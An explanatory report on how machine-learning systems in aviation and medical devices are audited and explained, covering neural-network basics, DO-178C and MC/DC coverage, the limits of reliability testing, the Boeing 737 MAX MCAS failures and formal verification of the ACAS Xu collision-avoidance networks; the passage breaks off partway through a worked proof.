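# Auditable and Explainable AI in Aviation and Medical Diagnosis

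## What it means to audit or explain an automated decision

An audit of an automated system is an independent check of the evidence that the system and the process behind it meet a stated requirement. An explanation describes why the system produced a particular output, in terms suited to the person receiving it. Civil aviation and medicine depend heavily on both. An outside assessor must examine the evidence before a manufacturer can market an airliner or any medical device outside the lowest-risk categories.

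For most of the history of software, audit evidence rested on rules that engineers had written down. A reviewer could read a rule, find the code that implemented it, and test that code. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples and a procedure for learning from them. The finished system may find a runway in a camera image, or signs of eye disease in a photograph of the retina, by a method that nobody specified, so much of the traditional evidence does not exist.

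### How a neural network computes

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A network is a long calculation made of small, nearly identical steps. Each step, a "neuron", takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function turns negative results into zero, so that a neuron with two inputs computes

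y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

A neuron with inputs of 0.8 and 0.2, weights of 1.5 and −2, and a bias of 0.1 computes the sum 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 and passes on 0.9. If the second input rises to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.3 and the neuron passes on zero. Neurons form layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. In an image network, the first inputs are pixel brightnesses, and the last layer gives a score, such as 0.93 for "disease present". The developer chooses the threshold above which the software raises an alarm.

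Nobody types in the weights. In supervised learning, the commonest method, developers collect examples with the right answer attached and start from arbitrary weights. An algorithm measures the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers with a cost function, C, and changes every weight a little in the direction that narrows the gap:

w ← w − η · ∂C/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times over the examples. Developers of safety-related products usually freeze the weights afterwards. A frozen network of this kind gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and testers can run it like any other program. Its opacity has nothing to do with chance.

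An automated decision is hard to explain from a neural network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual hypothesis for this is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a network having to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so that concepts share neurons. A single concept can also be spread across many neurons in several layers, and *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) gives "three-armed spiral galaxy" as an example. Some neurons do track one concept, perhaps a frequent or important one, but an auditor cannot count on finding such a neuron for the concept that matters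 to the audit.

No single weight in a neural network is a rule, because changing one can shift the outputs for many inputs, and a weight has no meaning apart from the others. Auditors of conventional flight software rely on traceability, the documented links between each safety requirement and the design, code and tests that meet it. In a neural network, they cannot trace a requirement to a specific passage of code. In a conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned Asia-Pacific aviation authorities of this difficulty and added that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

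### Auditability, explainability and interpretability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. It defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes that develop and maintain it, to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain the system. For example, if the maker of a diagnostic device has kept the training data, every version of the model, the test results and a log of each use, an outsider can audit the device even if nobody can say why it flagged a particular scan. If the maker of another device kept no records, an auditor could do very little with it, even if it showed a plausible reason beside every result.

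Besides keeping records, the parties to an audit must fix the policy, scope, records and decision rule before the check begins, and the auditor must be able to obtain the records, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a chapter on software that carries out tasks by itself. Fixing the rule in advance prevents a company from choosing its pass mark after seeing the score. An audit does not require publishing the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "authorised parties" to be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, so companies could still keep trade secrets from the public.

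Whether an automated decision is explainable depends on who needs the explanation. One that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a pilot. The second issue of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024) defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate ...", on how an application produces its results.

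An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to see directly how it works. The best-known case for preferring such models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). Rudin pointed to COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a model of three if-then rules predicted rearrest about as accurately using only age and the number of past crimes.

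Rudin criticized post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. She argued that an explanation that completely matched the model's computation would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs while misstating their causes. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the American data. An explanation that mentions only race could match most of the model's predictions even though the model never uses race. Such an explanation has low faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output.

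The argument rules out a complete explanation that is simpler than the model, but not a partial one, as long as someone tests whether it is true. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep networks have a large performance advantage, but she holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Many of the systems now reaching aviation and medical regulators work on images.

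Official bodies define these terms differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability to "why", meaning what the output signifies to the user. This sense of interpretability differs greatly from Rudin's, which refers to the form of the model. Medical regulators treat explainability as one aspect of transparency. Two regulations may therefore use the same word for different requirements.

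### Who asks for an account

EASA names four groups that need explanations: those who develop a system, those who certify it, those who work with it, and those who later analyse what it did. Developers can inspect the system themselves. Certifiers, pilots or clinicians, and investigators want different things from an explanation, but they all depend on what the developer gives them.

If a camera system warns crews on final approach of objects on the runway, its certifier, the pilots and an accident investigator each need different information about it. The certifier has months to judge the system over its whole operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, including kinds of runway, weather and angles of sunlight, so a good explanation of one warning is of little use. The pilots have seconds, and need to know where the object is, the system's confidence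 in the detection, and whether the conditions are still ones it was designed for. Details of the training data would only distract them. If the aircraft then hits something, the investigator needs the images the system received, its outputs in order, and the crew's response. EASA wants manufacturers to record enough to reconstruct that sequence. Because official accident investigations aim to prevent the next accident, the investigator also has to find out whether the fault could recur in other aircraft.

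In medicine, some software examines head scans and moves suspected bleeds to the top of a radiologist's list. The regulator wants to know how many bleeds it finds and how many false alarms it raises in patients like those it will be used on. The radiologist has to judge one patient's scan. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts, recommends telling such users about known failure modes, confidence intervals and patient groups that are poorly represented in the data. It also recommends giving the "logic" of an output, but only when it is available and easily understood, so the maker of an opaque network can follow the principles without supplying it. After a missed bleed, the hospital or the manufacturer has to establish which version of the software was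 running, which images it received, what score it gave, and whether anyone opened the scan in time.

Users tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is known as automation bias, and a persuasive explanation can strengthen this tendency. How a certifier responds to an explanation at a desk, with the correct answer available, is a poor guide to how a clinician will respond to it during a night shift.

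### Four kinds of evidence

Audit evidence is anything that lets an outsider check a claim about a system's safety. It can be records of the development process, mathematical proofs, performance measurements, or logs and explanations of individual decisions.

**Process records.** Aircraft makers work under development assurance, a disciplined, documented process whose rigour rises with the harm a failure could cause. It produces requirements, design reviews, test plans and results. For systems that learn from data, EASA proposes an adaptation called learning assurance, which examines the learning process and whether the data are correct, complete and representative. These records are indirect evidence, because they show that people looked for mistakes methodically but not whether any remain. They also depend on developers keeping them, and Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often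 regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. They also report that outsiders give internal audits little credence, partly because companies rarely share the results.

**Proof.** Formal verification shows that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. One such property, which EASA includes among its definitions, is stability:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

A stability proof shows that if two inputs x and x′ differ by less than δ, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) differ by less than ε. If a runway camera's score for a clear runway is more than ε below the alarm threshold, then no change in the image smaller than δ can set off a false warning. Ordinary testing cannot establish this, because it does not cover the images that lie between the test images. But the proof establishes only stability, and a network that gave the same wrong answer to every image would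 also be stable.

An assessor can measure a system's performance by running it on cases not used in its training and counting the errors. The result holds for cases like those in the test, so the choice of test cases matters as much as the score. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials. That may be low enough for a diagnostic test when the alternative is a doctor who also makes errors. It is far too high for an aircraft function that must not fail in many millions of flights, which helps explain why aviation authorities put so much weight on process.

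**Logs and explanations.** A log records what went into the system, what came out, when, and under which version. An explanation adds a reason for the output. For image networks, the reason is often a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the image that, according to some method, influenced the output. An investigator can compare a log with other recordings, and can detect tampering if the designers provided for it. An explanation needs a separate test of its faithfulness before it counts as evidence. Standards for AI logs are not yet settled. ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft when *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* appeared in October 2026.

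### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Medical regulators mostly express measured performance in three proportions. Suppose that 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 810 out of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 90 out of 180, or 50%, so half of the people who test positive do not have the disease.

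The first two figures describe the test's behaviour in the sick and in the healthy. Positive predictive value depends also on how common the disease is. With prevalence p, it equals

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

If only 10 people in the 1,000 have the disease, the same test finds 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value drops to about 8%. Any alarm for a rare event has the same problem, including a cockpit warning of obstacles on runways that are nearly always clear. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold on the network's score, but the system will then usually miss more real cases.

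Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, can hide the problem. The test in the table is right 900 times in 1,000, but a test that declared everyone healthy would be right just as often, with a sensitivity of zero. NIST therefore advises pairing any accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use.

### What binds a company

Law binds everyone within its scope. The main statute in European aviation is the Basic Regulation of 2018. It is supported by many technical documents, which *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) sorts by issuer. EASA publishes certification specifications, which set out what a design must achieve, and acceptable means of compliance, which describe ways of showing it. Industry bodies such as EUROCAE write standards. A standard has legal force only when a law or contract requires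 it, but it gains practical weight when a regulator accepts it as a way to comply. A company may usually propose another way, but it must then show that this way is good enough.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a design meets the applicable requirements. The holder of an aircraft type certificate must keep to the approved design, seek approval for changes, and report and correct dangerous faults in service. Approval of a medical device works more like permission to sell it for a stated purpose. The maker must go back to the assessor before making significant changes and must report serious harm. In the EU, the assessor for most devices above the lowest risk class is a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to examine products before sale. Neither certification nor approval obliges the manufacturer to make each output explainable, unless a specific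 rule requires it.

Guidance does not bind companies. EASA states that its Concept Paper is not definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval, and the FDA and its partners offer their transparency principles as "considerations". In practice, though, EASA may bring the Concept Paper into a project through a Certification Review Item, a document for settling points that existing rules do not cover, and an applicant who wants a certificate will find that difficult to ignore.

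Much of what European authorities have written about AI in aircraft is still in draft and therefore not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and in June 2026 it released a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper for ten weeks of comment. The AI Act itself has been in force since August 2024, with duties that take effect in stages. For high-risk systems it requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation and logs. However, Verma and colleagues note that the Act treats explainability as essential but prescribes no technique for achieving it in an audit.

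## How conventional flight software is audited

An audit of conventional flight software begins with the harm a failure could cause. Two standards from SAE International, an engineering society, set out the steps. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers the methods of safety assessment. Early in a project, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment, in which it works out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or misbehaved and sorts the results by severity. The severity class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the manufacturer must develop any software involved. DO-178C, the software standard of the American body RTCA, grades that strictness from level A, the strictest, to level E.

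The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the severity classes and probabilities in this table, and the last column adds the usual DO-178C level.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
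| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. At level A, someone other than the developer must verify 30 of the objectives, compared with two at level D.

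### Where the billion hours come from

The limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. By the FAA's account, the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

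10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that just meets the limit, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The FAA treats the limit as a guideline and can accept a calculated result up to three times higher. A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

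Engineers reach such low figures by combining independent parts. Suppose a backup valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, and the main valve fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft loses both valves at a rate of 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. This works for parts that wear out at rates engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first flight, and two computers running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake together. The billion-hour requirement excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note, and software gets an assurance level instead of a probability.

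Engineers used to find design errors in simple systems by testing them exhaustively. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance instead. It explains that engineers may be unable to list all of a complex system's states, or there may be too many tests to run.

### One requirement, from hazard to test

Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown to reduce lift so that the wheels can brake. If they rose shortly before touchdown, the aircraft could fall, so this failure is classed as catastrophic and the software as level A. A simplified requirement might be to command the spoilers to rise if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the landing gear is carrying weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C).

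The auditor may be an FAA engineer or, for much of the work, an employee of the manufacturer whom the FAA has authorised to act for it. The auditor first inspects the hazard assessment and the requirement itself, checking whether "catastrophic" is the right class and whether one broken wheel-speed sensor could make C true in the air. If it could, that single failure would be enough to cause a crash, because pilots arm the spoilers before landing, and the design would need several sensors that have to agree. A mistake here is particularly dangerous because most of the later checks compare the software with the requirement, even if the requirement is wrong.

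Designers next break the requirement down until a programmer can work from it. They decide what wheel speed counts as spinning, how long the gear must carry weight before the software stops treating it as a bounce, and how often the program repeats the check. Some of these details do not follow from any higher requirement. DO-178C calls them derived requirements, and the designers must send them to the safety engineers, who check whether they introduce new hazards. An auditor can pick one detail, such as the wheel-speed threshold, and follow the links up to the reason for it and down to the code and the tests.

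The code for this requirement may be a single line:

`deploy := armed and (weight_on_gear or wheels_spinning)`

A reviewer compares each line of code with its low-level requirement and looks for code that has no requirement. The auditor samples the records of these reviews. The compiler then translates the source code into machine instructions. At level A, the manufacturer must also verify any instructions that nobody can trace directly to the source code.

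Testers write their cases from the requirements, not the code. A tester who works from the code tends to take whatever it does as the expected result and cannot notice a requirement the programmer forgot, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide to the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B. The cases must include abnormal conditions, such as a wheel-speed signal that cuts out. Under the guide, the auditor reviews the test plans, cases, procedures and results, the reviewers' checklists, and the explanation of every failed test. The auditor also decides whether the test tools need their own qualification, since a faulty tool could hide errors in the program.

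### Modified condition/decision coverage

Even when every requirement has a test, parts of the program may never have run, and they might do something nobody intended. To find such code, the manufacturer measures structural coverage, the share of the code's structure that the requirements-based tests have exercised. Levels A to C require statement coverage, meaning every statement has run at least once. Levels A and B also require decision coverage, meaning every decision has come out both true and false.

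Both measures are weak. One test is enough to run the spoiler line. Decision coverage needs only two tests, one in which the spoilers rise and one in which they stay down, and C can be false in both. If the programmer had left C out, both tests would still pass.

Level A therefore adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A full check of "A and (B or C)" would need all eight combinations of true and false. MC/DC needs four:

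| Test | A: armed | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. In the same way, tests 1 and 3 show that B affects it, and tests 3 and 4 show that C does.

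MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ, so the saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five level A units from airliners of the 1990s. About four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

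Code can achieve full coverage and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". The spoilers will now rise whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot has not armed them. All four tests in the table still pass, and they still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty line. The tests would reveal the error if test 2 were instead an unarmed landing with the wheels spinning and no weight on the gear. That case, paired with test 4, demonstrates the effect of A equally well. A careful tester working from the requirement would probably have included it, but coverage is 100% either way, so the auditor has to read the test cases as well as the coverage figure.

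### The same measure on a neural network

The program that runs a simple neural network consists largely of a few loops. For one layer, they look like this:

```
for each neuron i:
    s = b[i]
    for each input j:
        s = s + w[i][j] * x[j]
    y[i] = max(0, s)
```

Processing one image runs every statement in the network's code. Apart from the loop counters, the only decision is whether s is above zero, and in a layer of several hundred neurons it will almost certainly be above zero for some and below for others. That decision has a single condition, so one image can achieve full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100% coverage.

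The figure would be just as high for a useless network. If a developer retrained a runway detector on wrongly labelled images until it mistook motorways for runways, the weights would change without affecting the loops. A stricter measure could treat each neuron as a separate on/off decision, but no requirement determines when a particular neuron should be on, whereas the requirement in the spoiler example gave the correct outcome of every test.

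DO-178C is still useful here because an indexing error in the loops would ruin the output. A code audit can establish that the loops multiply and add correctly, but it does not assess the weights, which the network depends on to find runways.

### Why testing alone cannot reach the target

If coverage fails, a manufacturer might hope to test the finished system for long enough to demonstrate its reliability directly. Suppose that it fails with probability p in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n rule for error-free trials, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this chance to 5%:

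(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that the probability of failure is no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would have to run the software without failure for three billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years. During that time nobody could change the software, the conditions would have to match those of real service, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

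Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion by a different calculation. Using a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, they found that a tester would wait on average more than a million years to see one failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

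Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after one bug was removed and 0.0008 after six were removed. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed for the program to meet the requirement. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs they analysed, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

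Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Manufacturers also can't easily show that their own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which joint failures are a thousand times more common than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would most likely reveal none.

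Littlewood and Strigini approached the question through degrees of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 good hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To expect a billion with even odds, the observer must first have seen a billion, or have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

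Littlewood and Strigini also found that a good development process is weak evidence that the software it produces will succeed. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. They held that proofs could help but could not remove the doubt, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world.

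Their argument counts against conventional certification as much as against its alternatives. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on the debate, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the practices in the standards improve the chances of success. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but these are only valid if the simulator and the program that judges the answers are correct. They also argued that good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, which is different from evidence of a particular failure rate. Others had used the same arithmetic to defend DO-178B, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, it is reasonable to certify software without that demonstration.

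The best argument for the regime is its safety record. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because it still considers aircraft systems' safety in service acceptable. That record comes from software that people wrote from requirements and the fail-safe designs around it. Neural networks have no comparable record in critical flight functions.

### What the standards committee found missing

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to study whether existing standards were adequate for machine learning. The committee first produced *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own, and they list six problem areas.

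The most general concern is that current standards for systems, software and hardware do not provide for specifications that consist of data or for the uncertainty of statistical design. A closely related concern is how to capture and trace requirements. According to a later presentation by the committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the machine develops the low-level design of a learned model. An auditor can expect an engineer to explain why the spoilers' wheel-speed threshold has its value, whereas the explanation for a weight in a runway detector is that training produced it.

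This dependence on data raises two further concerns. First, the training data may be incomplete, incorrect or unrepresentative. If they include no wet runways at night, the detector may fail on them even if the code is correct. Second, the network may behave in unintended ways. In conventional software, coverage analysis identifies code that the tests never ran, and engineers can then check what it is for. In a network, every part runs on every input, so coverage analysis would not reveal an unwanted response to a rare pattern.

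The committee's remaining concerns are explainability and integration with conventional systems. Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what a model does. Conventional programs are usually written to assume that a sensor reading is either valid or flagged as faulty. A network's output may be right 98% of the time, and the designers of every system that uses it have to allow for the other 2%. The committee went on to draft ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for learning assurance.

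### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of conventional flight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS did what its requirements specified, and the official investigations did not trace either crash to a coding error.

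Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose when that angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These three conditions form the same kind of decision as the spoiler rule, and four tests would give it full MC/DC, but all four could pass without revealing what happens when the sensor is wrong.

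The error came earlier, in the hazard assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull back, correct the trim and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser motor. The rules did not require the detailed analysis for a major failure that they require for a catastrophic one, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, published in October 2019, found that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Because of those assumptions, relying on a single sensor had seemed acceptable and had met the certification requirements.

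The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had missed the problem because they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also made the control column shake, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to notice the stabiliser moving amid these warnings, and the Lion Air crew had not been told that MCAS existed.

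The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Even so, a safety case that depends on the crew has to hold for ordinary crews under stress, and there was early evidence against this one. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

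The audit trail was also incomplete. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents about the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that none of the documents submitted to the FAA contained an assessment of MCAS as one complete function. Every link from requirement to code could be in order even though no assessor had an up-to-date view of MCAS as a whole.

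The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with new software and mandatory simulator training. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restricts the FAA's power to delegate decisions on a critical design feature until the agency has validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature.

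The FAA's 2024 guidance implements another part of the Act, which covers documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. Where a safety assessment relies on the crew, manufacturers should verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can act in time. They should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and should not use crew action as a substitute for proper design. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the pilots respond successfully.

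## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network

A computer can sometimes prove how a neural network will respond to every input in a stated range, whereas coverage testing provides no information about the network's weights. A popular test case is a set of small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to improve on TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment that large airliners carry. Every second, ACAS Xu chooses one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

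### From score tables to 45 networks

Nobody wrote rules for ACAS Xu such as "turn right if the intruder comes from the left". The designers treated an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results, and had a computer work out the best decision for each situation in advance. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance ρ to the intruder, the direction θ in which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each situation s and advisory a, the computer calculates a score:

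Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate penalty, heavy for a near-collision and light for an alert. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The maximum is over the next advisory a′, assuming the system gives the best advice from then on. The method, dynamic programming, produces a large table. In flight, the system looks up its situation in the table and gives the advisory with the highest score.

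The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a thinned-out version with five scores for each of 120 million situations, which still needed more than 2 GB. They estimated that older certified avionics could hold about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

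They first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the table. It needed only 2.4 MB, and its best advisory differed from the table's in 2% of situations. But running it took 50 times as long as looking up the table, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second. They therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, 45 in all. The aircraft runs only one of them in each situation, which is slightly faster than looking up the original table.

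In simulations, the first set of small networks had near mid-air collisions in 1.85 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. The researchers found that an abrupt penalty in the table was hard for a smooth function to approximate, so they removed it from the training data and added it back afterwards. After this and another change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45. The final networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

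The ACAS Xu standard, which RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275, uses tables. The 45 networks are a research prototype outside the standard. Researchers kept using them because they are public, small and relevant to safety, and their inputs have clear physical meanings.

### A safety property as inequalities

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for an early prototype of the 45 networks, each of which has five inputs, five outputs and 300 neurons. In this prototype the lowest score, not the highest, marks the best advisory. The third property states that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it becomes:

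1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

⇒ the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five.

The limits on θ place the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and a ψ of at least 3.10 means it is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The time τ and the previous advisory do not appear because they determine which of the 45 networks the aircraft uses.

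These ranges contain too many inputs to test one by one. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an input that meets all the conditions but for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

### A proof on two neurons

A toy network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

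y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is short for max(0, z). Suppose the safety property is that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest approach is to follow the range of possible values through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is correct but too weak to prove the property. The calculation assumes that both neurons can reach 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

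A verifier can do better by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron passes on x and the second gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
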